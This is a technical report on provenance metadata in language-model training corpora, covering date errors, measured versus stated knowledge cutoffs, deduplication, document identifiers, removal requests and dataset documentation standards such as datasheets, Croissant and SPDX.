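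Publication dates extracted from web pages can be wrong. Some sites overwrite the publication date whenever an editor changes the article. A visible date may belong to a comment or a related story, and 03/12/2019 means 12 March in the United States but 3 December in Britain. Some page headers display the current day, so a program may record the capture date as the creation date of every article on the site. Many pages, such as shop listings, have no date, and a program that always returns one will return a wrong date for them.

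Error rates for extracted dates differ between kinds of site, so builders should measure their own. If a builder checks 200 extracted dates against the pages by hand and finds 20 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 15%. The builder can state this range in the datasheet and note in each record which tag or text supplied the date.

Library catalogues also contain errors, though they look more dependable. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) audited the dates in a corpus of 294,369 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918, most of them periodical issues from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library. For 166,648 documents, the identifier also contains a year, which matches the catalogue year in 98.6% of cases. This shows consistency more than accuracy, since a cataloguer may have copied one year from the other. Among the 3,978 documents that had not come through Polish digital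 libraries, Kocur found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions and 27 public uploads without a rights statement. None of these 40 problems could be detected from the date field.

A catalogue date can also be correct but belong to something other than the text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. For a book, the main catalogue date is the year of printing, but for a journal it may be the year the series began. Later volumes of journals that started before 1913 therefore got through the date filter. In tests, the model gave information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the team traced to such volumes.

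Translations cause a similar problem. Wolne Lektury, a Polish online library that supplied a small part of Kocur's corpus, classifies works by the period of the original. Eleven volumes of Proust entered the corpus this way, although the Polish translation dates from the late 1930s.

Keeping the date as the source gave it lets readers check the conversion. *Open Korean Historical Corpus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 17.7 million documents from the 7th century to 2025. Each record has a `year` field, and an example newspaper record also keeps the original wording, a phrase in Chinese characters for the year 1905 of the Western calendar. The collection date is less exact, since the paper gives one period, May to October 2025, for the whole corpus.

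### Stated and effective knowledge cutoffs

Developers usually publish a model's knowledge cutoff, often a single month after which the training data supposedly ends. Reliable dates in the corpus would let them give more detail. The latest capture date sets a hard limit, because a page cannot contain news from after the crawler's visit. The creation dates show how much of the text comes from each period before that, which may be very little for the last few months.

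In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed how far these dates can diverge. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' perplexity on each version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

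Models trained on The Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama models' training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the models best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023.

Old copies survive in new crawls because other websites republish Wikipedia articles and seldom update them. Text captured in 2023 can therefore date from 2016. Deduplication also missed copies that differed only in spaces or citation numbers. The Pile did not have this problem because its builders included their Wikipedia copy three times, which outweighed the stray versions. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an earlier effective cutoff.

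This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to each word, which developers of closed models often withhold. In more recent studies, researchers ask models questions tied to specific dates and look for the month in which the answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,226 facts about US share prices, interest rates and other economic figures. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has 200 questions about Chinese and American finance for every month from January 2023 to September 2026.

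| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, with a further drop in January 2025 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | December 2024, with a partial drop in February 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
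| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li, Wan and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li, Wan and colleagues |

The two results for Llama 3.3 are more than two years apart, probably because models retain major news better than exact prices. An effective cutoff therefore depends on the subject as well as the model. For the two newest models, the measured dates are later than the stated ones. Part of the gap arises because Li, Wan and colleagues report the first month in which accuracy has reached its low level, and the decline starts earlier. But when they repeated the measurement on resampled questions, 90% of the dates for GPT-5.6 Sol still fell between March and June 2026, after the stated cutoff. Later training stages may have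 added newer text.

One model can also have two official cutoffs. Anthropic gives Claude Haiku 4.5 a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025. Li, Wan and colleagues measured February 2025, though with a wide margin of error. Third parties can also report different cutoffs for the same model. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how models generate research ideas, lists June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, while Pęzik and colleagues give July.

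### Fair tests of forecasting

Cutoffs matter to people who test whether a model can forecast. They often run backtests, asking the model to predict past events, such as last year's share prices, and comparing its predictions with what happened. If the training text contains the outcome, the model may recall it and appear to have predicted it.

Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date does not solve this. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict past economic figures, mostly from four options, and it was right 76% of the time. When they told it to answer as if the figure had not yet come out, it was still right 75% of the time, though the share of answers it labelled as already known fell from 39% to 1%. Testers also cannot rely on a model's own reports of what it knows. On facts from before its measured cutoff that GPT-5 had labelled as unknown, it chose the correct value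 75% of the time, against 33% for later facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's administrative reform, cites a similar finding for models without a reasoning stage. Telling them to assume an earlier cutoff suppressed knowledge causally related to a later event in only about 19% of cases.

It is safer to use only events from after the cutoff, provided the tester has the right date. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tests five models on questions that closed on or after 1 September 2026. It lists Claude Opus 4.7's cutoff as early 2025, about 20 months earlier. But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026, so the gap is actually closer to eight months. The test is still valid because every question closed after the cutoff. With questions from late 2025, the same mistake would have included events the model could have read about.

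The damage from leaked outcomes depends on the task. Li, Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' quarterly earnings from memory. It was right for 87% of the quarters reported before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those reported after the decline ended. When the same model forecast earnings from older company documents, its error rose for the later quarters, but an older control model's error also rose, and the difference between them was not significant.

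### Models trained only on earlier text

To train a model that cannot recall events after a cutoff, such as the start of 2015, the builder has to keep later text out of the training data and must choose which date to filter by. Filtering web pages by capture date guarantees that none contain later text, but it discards the many older pages that a crawler reached only after the cutoff. Filtering by creation date would recover those pages, but any that their owners updated after the cutoff could include later facts.

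A capture date is also a poor guide to the period a text comes from. *TiMoE* (2025) describes a set of small models, each trained on one slice of time, with a router that excludes any model newer than the year in question. This system gave about 15% fewer answers that did not fit the year, but scored slightly lower on standard benchmarks. However, each slice could also contain text from earlier periods, so recent knowledge was underrepresented.

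Capture dates don't help with old books, because libraries scanned them only recently. Dating them depends on the catalogue, so Kocur also searched the text for signs of later writing, such as the word *gestapo*, ISBNs, and years after 1918 in phrases that give a date. The search needed careful tuning because old texts can appear to contain later years. A loan from 1908 had repayments scheduled until 1968, and optical character recognition, the software that turns scanned pages into text, had misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia. Together, the audit and the removal of duplicates excluded 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text. The number of documents containing the word *hitler* fell from 331 to zero.

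Kocur estimates that known later writing from Wolne Lektury still makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The lower figure counts only texts that are certainly too late, and the upper includes every work whose author or translator lived past 1918. Later text in the scanned part could also have gone undetected if it contained no modern words or dates.

Luo and colleagues tested for leakage by asking models about 1,744 historical events. Under their looser criterion, an answer was correct if it added accurate information about the event, even if the year was wrong.

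| Model | Cutoff | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The figures for Talkie-1930 and TypewriterLM are for instruction-trained versions. A low figure in the last column is good evidence against leakage only if the model also does well on earlier events. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing, but it could hardly recall anything. Talkie-1930 has the best recall of the four and also correctly identified the US president in 1936. Qian and colleagues had the same problem with modern time-restricted models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models' accuracy was close to chance both before and after the cutoff, so the test could not show whether the restriction worked.

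Instruction training usually relies on recent examples, which can reintroduce knowledge from after the cutoff. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) requires both the pretraining text and the instruction data to date from before the cutoff. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes using GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to discard every example that mentions real events, people or specific dates. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They took the answers from texts of 1913 or earlier and rejected any answer with a word not found in its source passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "must".

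### Copyright and permission

A wrong creation date can also make a protected text appear to be in the public domain. Song and colleagues treat Korean texts published before 1963 as public domain, so a one-year error can change whether they may include an article in full. Kocur found 79 translations that were still in copyright although their originals were much older. These could stay in the corpus only because Wolne Lektury publishes them under free licences.

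The capture and collection dates show which permissions applied when somebody made a copy. In the summer of 2026 the server of Polona, the Polish National Library's digital collection, refused Kocur's requests for its scanned text, so none of it entered the corpus. By November anyone could download the public domain part without logging in. Conversely, Cheng and colleagues report that Common Crawl stopped copying the *New York Times* and removed its articles from recent crawls because of copyright concerns. A corpus builder in 2025 may therefore receive an article captured in 2019 that a new crawl would not include. A record with only one of the two dates would not show this change.

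## What happens to the record when documents are filtered, merged and re-released?

Builders usually collect a document's identifier, address and dates at the start, then change the text many times before training a model on it. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* uses "provenance" only for a document's origin and calls the history of later changes "data lineage". Builders who lose the history often lose the origin too, because nobody can trace the final text back to its source page.

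### How processing breaks the link

Text extraction programs keep the article and discard the rest of the page, including the footer, where many sites put the licence notice. A corpus builder therefore has to read the licence before extracting the text.

Splitting documents causes a similar loss. Danish Dynaword has a 38,684-token record for a book by Karl Larsen, and the opening lines include the author's name and a 1922 copyright notice. If a builder cut the book into 2,000-token pieces, only the first of the 20 pieces would contain the name and the notice, and a quality filter might well discard that piece because a title page is poor prose. Each piece therefore needs the identifier of the whole book, a part number and its character positions in the original.

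Near-duplicate removal does the most damage because it deletes whole records. Most builders use MinHash, which condenses each text into a short list of fingerprints so that a program can compare billions of documents. *FineWeb2* (2025), on Hugging Face's multilingual web corpus, describes typical settings. The program breaks each text into overlapping sequences of five words, computes 112 fingerprints from them and arranges these in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as near-duplicates if they agree on every fingerprint in at least one group. If *s* is the share of their distinct sequences that the two have in common, the probability of this is

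1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5% for documents that share half their sequences, 56% for those that share 70%, and 92% for those that share 80%. For copies in the middle of that range, a difference in leftover menu or advertisement text can affect whether the program merges them.

FineWeb2 keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes ranking documents by source and quality to choose which one to keep, with a fixed rule for ties. This makes the choice repeatable, but the builder keeps the original publisher's version only if it ranks that version above those on sites that copy it. The Beam team also accepts some false positives, so it sometimes deletes a document that is not a copy.

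The `dedupe` command in the Dolma software uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that can show whether a text has probably occurred before but does not store the texts or their addresses. The program can therefore mark a later copy as a duplicate but cannot identify the earlier one.

AI2 went further for its later models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the team removed exact copies, then near-copies, and finally cut repeated passages from the remaining documents. The last two stages reduced 12.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, and some of those left no longer match their source pages. Some near-copies also remain, because the team ran the near-copy stage, which used MinHash, separately on 32 portions of the corpus and never compared documents in different portions.

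Many builders also redact personal data, for instance by replacing email addresses with a placeholder. The placeholder may hide the contact details of an author whom users must credit, and a person who wants a text removed can no longer find it by searching for the address.

Some builders repeat documents to give them more weight. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), 139 million documents in The Pile belong to 64.6 million groups of identical texts, because its builders deliberately repeated some sources. If a builder does this by copying rows, a removal program that stops at the first match leaves the other copies in place. It is safer to store each document once, with a weight, and repeat it only during training. FineWeb2 has a scheme of this kind, which repeats documents according to how much duplication its team found. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model,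 describes storing the number of duplicates with each document so that users can choose their own weights, but this count does not include the other copies' addresses.

The last of the four steps in Dolma's manual is converting the text to tokens. A token file is a long row of numbers with no room for other fields, and training software often cuts it into blocks of equal length, so one block can contain the end of one article and the start of another. To trace tokens back to their documents, a builder needs an index that gives the `source`, `id`, file and position of each document. At 40 bytes an entry, an index for Dolma's 4.4 billion documents would take 176 gigabytes, compared with about 6 terabytes for the tokens at two bytes each.

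### Counted and computed identifiers

AI2 requires document 12345 in the raw collection to remain document 12345 in every later version. The pair of `source` and `id` then permanently identifies the document, however the builder changes the text. Identifiers that a program assigns by counting often change between versions.

In September 2025 a contributor added *wiki-comments* (2025), 11,592 discussion pages from the Danish Wikipedia, to Danish Dynaword. The script goes through a copy of Wikipedia from 20 July 2025 and names the texts `wikicomment_0`, `wikicomment_1` and so on. According to the datasheet, maintainers can easily update the script to a newer copy. If they did, one new page near the beginning would shift every later number, and `wikicomment_500` would become a different text. The script also drops each page's address, so users could not detect the shift from the record. A note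 beside that step raises the possibility of adding the address somewhere.

NVIDIA's *Adding Document IDs* describes a function that builds each document's identifier from a code for the processing task and the document's position in that task. By default, the function stops with an error if the field already contains identifiers, but users can choose to overwrite them. NVIDIA recommends adding identifiers before filtering. These identifiers help trace documents through one run, but they do not replace an arXiv number or crawl record ID, which the builder should keep in a separate field.

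A program can instead compute an identifier from the content with a hash function, which turns any data into a short code. Software Heritage does this for its identifier, the SWHID. According to SWHID's *Core identifiers*, the program joins the word "blob", a space, the file's length, a null byte and the content, then hashes the result. The file name does not affect the identifier, and ISO/IEC's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025) stresses that nobody needs a registry to check a file.

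A computed identifier does not record where a document came from, however. The GPL, a common software licence, has the same SWHID in every project that includes an identical copy. The identifier also changes whenever a builder corrects a scanning error, so it cannot meet AI2's requirement. A corpus needs a stable `id` to name the document and a hash to identify the exact text. It is better to store two hashes, one of the file as collected and one of the processed text, so that users can tell whether the source or the processing has changed.

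### Codes that survive small edits

Ordinary hashes cannot link two copies of a document that differ by a comma. The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which ISO published as a standard in May 2024, is meant to link such copies. NISO's *Introducing the Newest ISO Identifier Standard* (2024) gives the example of an e-book with one edited page. The ordinary hashes of the two versions look unrelated, but comparing their ISCCs gives an estimate of how similar they are.

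An ISCC has several components, including one for the text and an Instance-Code that matches only identical files. Pan's *ISCC-UNIT Condent-Code Text*, a draft of the standard, describes how to compute the text component. The algorithm removes spaces and punctuation, ignores case and cuts the remaining text into overlapping fragments of 13 characters. It then hashes the fragments and uses MinHash to condense the hashes into a single code.

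A program compares two codes by counting the bits that differ. In an example from the ISCC reference software, a component replaced with a random value differs from the original in 33 of 64 bits, about half, as expected by chance. Replacing a six-letter word in an article of 2,500 letters affects only 18 fragments, so the old and new codes should be identical or nearly so. Inserting the word "not" would change the code just as little, so the ISCC cannot replace a hash.

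Pan also warns that different extraction programs can produce different codes from the same document. According to ISO's *International Standard Content Code (ISCC)* (2024), the standard does not cover registration, so someone who finds a match learns that two texts are similar but has no official register in which to look up the owner.

| Identifier | When new documents arrive | When somebody corrects the text | Same text on two sites |
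|---|---|---|---|
| Counter, such as `wikicomment_0` | May move to another text | Usually stays the same | Two identifiers |
| The source's own number, such as an arXiv number | Stays the same | Stays the same | Two identifiers |
| Content hash, such as a SWHID | Stays the same | Changes completely | One identifier |
| ISCC text component | Stays the same | Stays the same or changes slightly | One identifier |

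### Scores in separate files

AI2 keeps estimates such as toxicity scores in attribute files, so a builder can try several thresholds and apply the chosen one only when producing the final mixture. Rejected documents stay in the builder's store with their scores, which lets the builder explain later why a particular article is missing.

Attribute files match the documents row by row. If a builder deletes row 500 from the documents alone, the next document gets the deleted document's score, and every later score is also off by one row. A program can catch this by comparing `source` and `id` on each row.

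Editing a document's text can misalign its metadata. AI2's language scores refer to character positions, so if a program replaces a 25-character email address with a 7-character placeholder, every later position moves by 18 characters and the scores no longer line up with the text. Redacting after scoring, or scoring again after redaction, avoids this error. Dolma's `mix` command can replace strings while it combines the documents, which happens after scoring.

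### Three copies of one article

Suppose the crawler found the ferry article on three sites. The aggregator shortened the headline and the wiki corrected a spelling mistake, so the hashes differ, but MinHash still groups the copies together.

| Site | Captured | Licence label | What a user would conclude if only this record survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 21 April 2019 | All rights reserved | The article does not belong in an open corpus |
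| News aggregator | 2 June 2021 | CC BY 4.0 | Anyone may share it with credit to the name the aggregator gives |
| Local wiki | 14 February 2023 | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Anyone may share it, but adapted versions must have the same licence |

If the builder prefers clean pages, the aggregator's copy might win. The corpus would then offer the article under CC BY, and nobody could see that another site reserved all rights. The newspaper's address would also be gone, so a request to remove everything from its site would miss the article. A better record keeps the evidence from all three (hashes shortened, values invented):

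```
{
  "source": "web-crawl",
  "id": "a17",
  "text": "The island ferry stopped on Monday...",
  "license": "NOASSERTION",
  "license_method": "labels disagree; author not yet asked",
  "copies": [
    {"id": "a17", "url": "islandpost.example/2019/03/12/ferry",
     "captured": "2019-04-21", "license": "all rights reserved", "hash": "91c4"},
    {"id": "b52", "url": "newsgather.example/88213",
     "captured": "2021-06-02", "license": "CC-BY-4.0", "hash": "e07a"},
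    {"id": "c88", "url": "harbourwiki.example/Ferry",
     "captured": "2023-02-14", "license": "CC-BY-SA-4.0", "hash": "3bd9"}
  ]
}
```

`NOASSERTION` is the SPDX value for making no claim about the licence. The builder should leave the article out of an open release until somebody establishes who owns the copyright. The newspaper's copy is the oldest, which suggests that the other sites had no right to license the article, but the journalist may have kept the copyright and given the wiki permission.

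Automatically adopting the strictest licence label among a document's copies would be simple, but it would discard usable text. Many commercial sites republish Wikipedia articles under a footer that reserves all rights, so this rule would exclude the Wikipedia originals. The builder has to use the list of copies to look for the original source.

The order of the steps also matters. If the builder discards everything without an open licence before looking for duplicates, the newspaper's copy is already gone and the merged record contains only the two open labels. The FineWeb2 team removes duplicates before filtering, but does so to see how each filter affects the final corpus.

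### Versions and tests in Danish Dynaword

Between versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.14, Danish Dynaword grew more than sixfold, to 5.66 million documents. In *Dynaword*, Enevoldsen, Jensen and colleagues (2025) say they wanted a corpus that outsiders could extend and correct, since builders usually release a corpus once and never update it. They require a "traceable" licence for every source. For *Alice in Wonderland*, for example, the documentation should state that the author died in 1898, not just that the book is in the public domain.

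Under Danish Foundation Models' *CONTRIBUTING.md*, a contributor creates a folder with the data, a datasheet and, if possible, a script called `create.py` that rebuilds the data from the source. The contributor then runs the automated tests, updates the statistics, raises the version number and describes the change in the changelog. Norwegian Dynaword's *CONTRIBUTING.md* has the same checklist. Maintainers review the licence and the text, and can ask university lawyers about difficult cases. They rejected the Danish part of Common Corpus because most of its scanned text was unreadable.

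The tests check that identifiers are unique, columns have the right format, and no text is empty or duplicated. They cannot check whether an identifier will still belong to the same text next year, so `wiki-comments` could pass. Its published script contains a leftover command that ends the program before it saves any data, so anyone rebuilding the collection has to repair the script first.

Changelogs help users notice changes they would miss from an identifier alone. Danish Dynaword's *Changelog* (2025) records under version 1.2.0 that an earlier processing error had cut off the texts in MeMo, a collection of nineteenth-century novels. MeMo grew from 9.28 million tokens in version 1.1.0 to 113.74 million in version 1.2.7.

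Enevoldsen and colleagues report that contributors struggled to make minor corrections, such as deleting a few bad examples, because the available tools give reviewers little help with large data files. They worry that an attacker could insert harmful text unnoticed this way. One remedy would be to publish a list of every record's `source`, `id` and hash with each version, so that a program could compare two lists and show reviewers which records were added, deleted or altered.

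### Carrying out a removal request

Soldaini and colleagues provide a form for reporting documents in Dolma that contain personal data. To act on a report, the builder has to find the document, add its `source` and `id` to a blocklist, and apply the list to every new version. If the identifiers have changed since the report, applying the blocklist will delete the wrong text or nothing. If the builder has split the document, the list must cover every piece, which is possible only if each piece keeps the original document's identifier.

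A web page gets a new record ID at every crawl, so the blocklist also needs the page's address to keep the text out in future. A similarity code such as the ISCC can find copies on other sites, which have different addresses. Someone should review these matches before deleting them, since a similar text may be a different work or a lawful quotation.

According to Danish Foundation Models' *Danish Dynaword*, the maintainers respond to legitimate copyright complaints by removing "the affected sources" from the next release. This does not require document identifiers, but taken literally, the policy could remove a whole newspaper archive because of one article. If each record included a web address, the maintainers could remove only that article.

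### Removals and reproducible research

Researchers have good reasons to want a corpus that never changes. If two groups train on identical data, they can attribute the difference between their models to their methods. Donaghy and colleagues' bit-for-bit replay of a training step fails if even one document from that step is missing. Because parts of Danish Gigaword, an older collection, have been withdrawn, Enevoldsen and colleagues could compare their corpus only with the parts that are still public.

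Corpus maintainers usually track changes with numbered versions, and users of Danish Dynaword can request any past revision. A removed text therefore remains available in the older revisions, along with any personal details it contains, such as someone's address. Dynaword's removal policy covers the next release and does not mention earlier ones.

Deleting the text from old versions as well often does little harm to research. A thousand documents are about 0.02% of Danish Dynaword, too few to noticeably change most average test scores. But the loss is serious for studies of what a model memorised from those documents, and for repeating a training run exactly.

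When removing a document, a builder can delete the text but keep a marker with the `source`, `id`, hash, date and reason for removal. Researchers can then state exactly how their data differs from the original, and the attribute files still line up. For privacy requests, the public marker should contain only the `source`, `id` and date. An address could lead readers to the page the person wanted to hide, and anyone can reverse the hash of a very short text, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility.

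A university or library could also keep the complete version under restricted access, so that reviewers could still check a published result. This suits copyright complaints better than privacy ones, because a person who wants their medical history deleted may object to any surviving copy, and the law may support them. The builder cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded, but a published blocklist lets those users delete the same documents if their copies still have the identifiers.

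## What do dataset-level standards add?

Some facts about a corpus don't belong in the record for any one document, such as why the builder made the corpus, which sources they rejected and whom to contact about errors. A user choosing between corpora also needs an overview before downloading terabytes of text. Dataset-level standards specify which facts of this kind a builder should publish and in what form. They apply to a single dataset, whereas the public summary that EU law requires covers all the data used to train a model.

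### Datasheets and data cards

The oldest of these standards is a questionnaire that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. A dataset's creators answer the questions in prose, under the headings motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The name comes from the electronics industry, where a datasheet lists a component's operating limits.

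The datasheet that Soldaini and colleagues wrote for Dolma contains facts that the corpus's records could not supply. In the Common Crawl pages, for example, a rule against lines without closing punctuation flagged 22.73% of the data for removal, and the search for repeated paragraphs flagged 19.01%. Deleted text has no record, so nobody could work out these figures from the finished corpus.

Prose can also leave gaps that a program would not detect. Dolma's datasheet includes a question about when the builders collected the data and whether people created it in the same period. The answer refers the reader to a list of collection dates, such as 17 to 27 March 2023 for Common Crawl, but doesn't say whether the data was created in the same period.

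A datasheet also describes only one version. Dolma's gives 5.2 billion documents for version 1.0, while the later paper gives 4.4 billion. The datasheet also explains that AI2 removed copyright statements from the top of code files but kept each file's licence in the metadata. TensorFlow's copy has no `metadata` field, so its users get neither the copyright statements nor the licences.

In 2022, Google researchers proposed data cards, which present similar content as a structured summary for readers with different levels of expertise. Hugging Face calls each dataset's introductory page a "dataset card". Tags at the top of the card, such as the licence and language, are machine-readable, and the rest is prose.

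### One corpus in two formats

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It extends schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. *Croissant* (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024) divides a description into four layers: general information, the files, the structure of the records in them, and the meaning of the data for machine learning. The current version, 1.1, dates from 29 January 2026.

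Suppose the builder of an imaginary corpus called Shoreline has collected 50,000 documents about coasts in one JSONL file. A datasheet might describe them like this:

| Question | Builder's answer |
|---|---|
| Where does the data come from? | 40,000 papers from coastal journals, 8,000 pages from a coastal wiki and 2,000 reports from tide stations |
| When did you collect it, and does that match the period of writing? | We downloaded everything between 2 and 20 March 2026. The texts date from 1994 to 2026. |
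| What processing did you do? | We extracted the text of PDF files with pdf-to-text 2.1, removed near-copies and replaced email addresses with a placeholder. |
| What are the licences? | The papers are under various open licences, the wiki pages under CC BY-SA 4.0 and the reports under CC0. |

A Croissant file records most of the same facts in JSON. The example omits the usual prefix from web addresses and leaves out the opening lines, which state the Croissant version and define abbreviations such as `spdx:` for the SPDX licence list.

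```
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "shoreline",
  "description": "English texts about coasts",
  "url": "shoreline.example",
  "creator": {"@type": "sc:Organization", "name": "Shoreline Project"},
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "dateCreated": "2026-05-10",
  "datePublished": "2026-05-15",
  "license": ["spdx:CC-BY-4.0", "spdx:CC-BY-SA-4.0", "spdx:CC0-1.0"],
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": [
    {"@id": "journals.example"},
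    {"@id": "coastwiki.example"},
    {"@id": "tides.example"}
  ],
  "rai:dataCollectionTimeframe": ["2026-03-02", "2026-03-20"],
  "rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol": [
    "Extracted text from PDF files with pdf-to-text 2.1",
    "Removed near-copies",
    "Replaced email addresses with a placeholder"
  ],
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject",
    "@id": "corpus.jsonl",
    "contentUrl": "shoreline.example/corpus.jsonl",
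    "encodingFormat": "application/jsonlines",
    "sha256": "5d0c..."
  }]
}
```

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a name, description, address, creator, publication date, licence and list of files. It only recommends `dateCreated`, which here holds the build date. Users can check the `sha256` hash to confirm that they have the version described.

The `prov:` line uses PROV-O, a provenance vocabulary from W3C, the web's main standards body. The `rai:` lines come from Croissant's responsible-AI extension. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) has fields for information including collection methods, known biases, personal information and maintenance plans. Most take free text, so a program can find the processing steps in the example but would have to interpret the English descriptions to determine what they did.

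A search engine can use the Croissant file to list every dataset published since May that has a CC BY component. But the translation has lost the period in which the texts were written, because none of the required or recommended fields records it. The list of three licences also no longer shows that the wiki is under CC BY-SA. The specification defines `license` only as the licence of the dataset, so a reader might even think the whole corpus is available under any of the three.

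### Describing the fields of the records

A Croissant file can also explain what each field in the records means. This part of Shoreline's description covers two of them:

```
"recordSet": [{
  "@type": "cr:RecordSet",
  "@id": "documents",
  "dataType": "sc:CreativeWork",
  "key": [{"@id": "documents/source"}, {"@id": "documents/id"}],
  "field": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "documents/added",
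      "description": "When the builder downloaded the copy",
      "dataType": "sc:DateTime",
      "source": {"fileObject": {"@id": "corpus.jsonl"},
                 "extract": {"jsonPath": "$.added"}}
    },
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "documents/license",
      "description": "Licence of this document",
      "dataType": "sc:Text",
      "equivalentProperty": "sc:license",
      "source": {"fileObject": {"@id": "corpus.jsonl"},
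                 "extract": {"jsonPath": "$.license"}},
      "annotation": {
        "@type": "cr:Field",
        "@id": "documents/license/method",
        "description": "How the builder determined the licence",
        "dataType": "sc:Text",
        "source": {"fileObject": {"@id": "corpus.jsonl"},
                   "extract": {"jsonPath": "$.license_method"}}
      }
    }
  ]
}]
```

The `key` line specifies that `source` and `id` together identify a record, as in the Dolma format. The expression `$.license` selects the value of `license` on each line of the JSONL file. `equivalentProperty` links that value to schema.org's definition of a licence, whatever name the builder gave the field. If FineWeb and Common Corpus described their `date` fields this way, a program merging the two datasets could distinguish capture dates from creation dates.

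The annotation attaches the licence method to the licence. Version 1.1 recommends the same mechanism for recording the provenance of single values, such as who labelled an image. However, MLCommons leaves it to the reader of the file to interpret terms from outside vocabularies such as PROV-O, so an ordinary loading program may ignore them.

For continuously updated datasets, MLCommons recommends in its specification that owners keep the same version number when they only add recent data, and omit the hash of any file that is still changing. Two groups could then train on different text under the same version number. Builders can avoid this by putting each addition in a new file with its own hash, a pattern the specification also describes.

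There is little evidence on how easy Croissant is to use. Akhtar and colleagues asked nine volunteers to describe ten widely used datasets, with three people assigned to each dataset. They report that raters found the metadata readable, understandable, complete and concise, but all nine volunteers came from the community that develops Croissant.

### Standards for companies

SPDX, the source of the short licence names, began as a format for software bills of materials, which are lists of a product's components that companies use to trace licences and security flaws. SPDX 3.0 added a profile for datasets, and a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 5962 includes that profile.

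SPDX's *Dataset* requires exactly one declared and one concluded licence for each dataset. The declared licence is the one the dataset's creators state, and the concluded licence is the one whoever writes the SPDX description considers correct. For Shoreline, the declared value could be `CC-BY-4.0 AND CC-BY-SA-4.0 AND CC0-1.0`. If a company found that some of the journals had reserved all rights, it could leave that value in place and enter `NOASSERTION` as its own conclusion. Croissant's core fields do not make this distinction.

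The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM, designed its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) for businesses that acquire data from others. The standards cover eight subjects: source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use, and lineage (the history of changes). Each dataset also gets a unique metadata identifier. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, the help page of a demonstration tool, version 1.0.0 has 22 fields.

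IBM tested the standards in the internal review that decides which data its developers may use, and reported improvements. IBM had helped write the standards, so this is not independent evidence. OASIS, a body that publishes technical standards, has since set up a committee to refine them. In June 2025, the Alliance contributed *PR #31 Contribution of Excel spreadsheet with DPS and values (prototype)* to that committee. It is a spreadsheet with sample values, intended as an alternative to the Alliance's metadata generator.

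| Standard | Level of detail | Machine-readable | Licence | Source | Dates | Who uses or requires it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whole dataset, or one sheet per source | No | Prose | Prose | Collection period, in prose | AI2 for Dolma; Danish Dynaword requires one per source |
| Hugging Face dataset card | Whole dataset | Tags only | Tag | Mostly prose | Mostly prose | Dataset creators on Hugging Face |
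| Croissant 1.1 | Dataset, file, field or single value | Yes | Required, several values allowed | Optional | Publication date required; creation and modification dates recommended | Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate it; NeurIPS requires it |
| Croissant responsible-AI extension | Mostly whole dataset | Field names yes, contents mostly free text | In the core format | Description of the raw data | Collection period | NeurIPS requires some of its fields |
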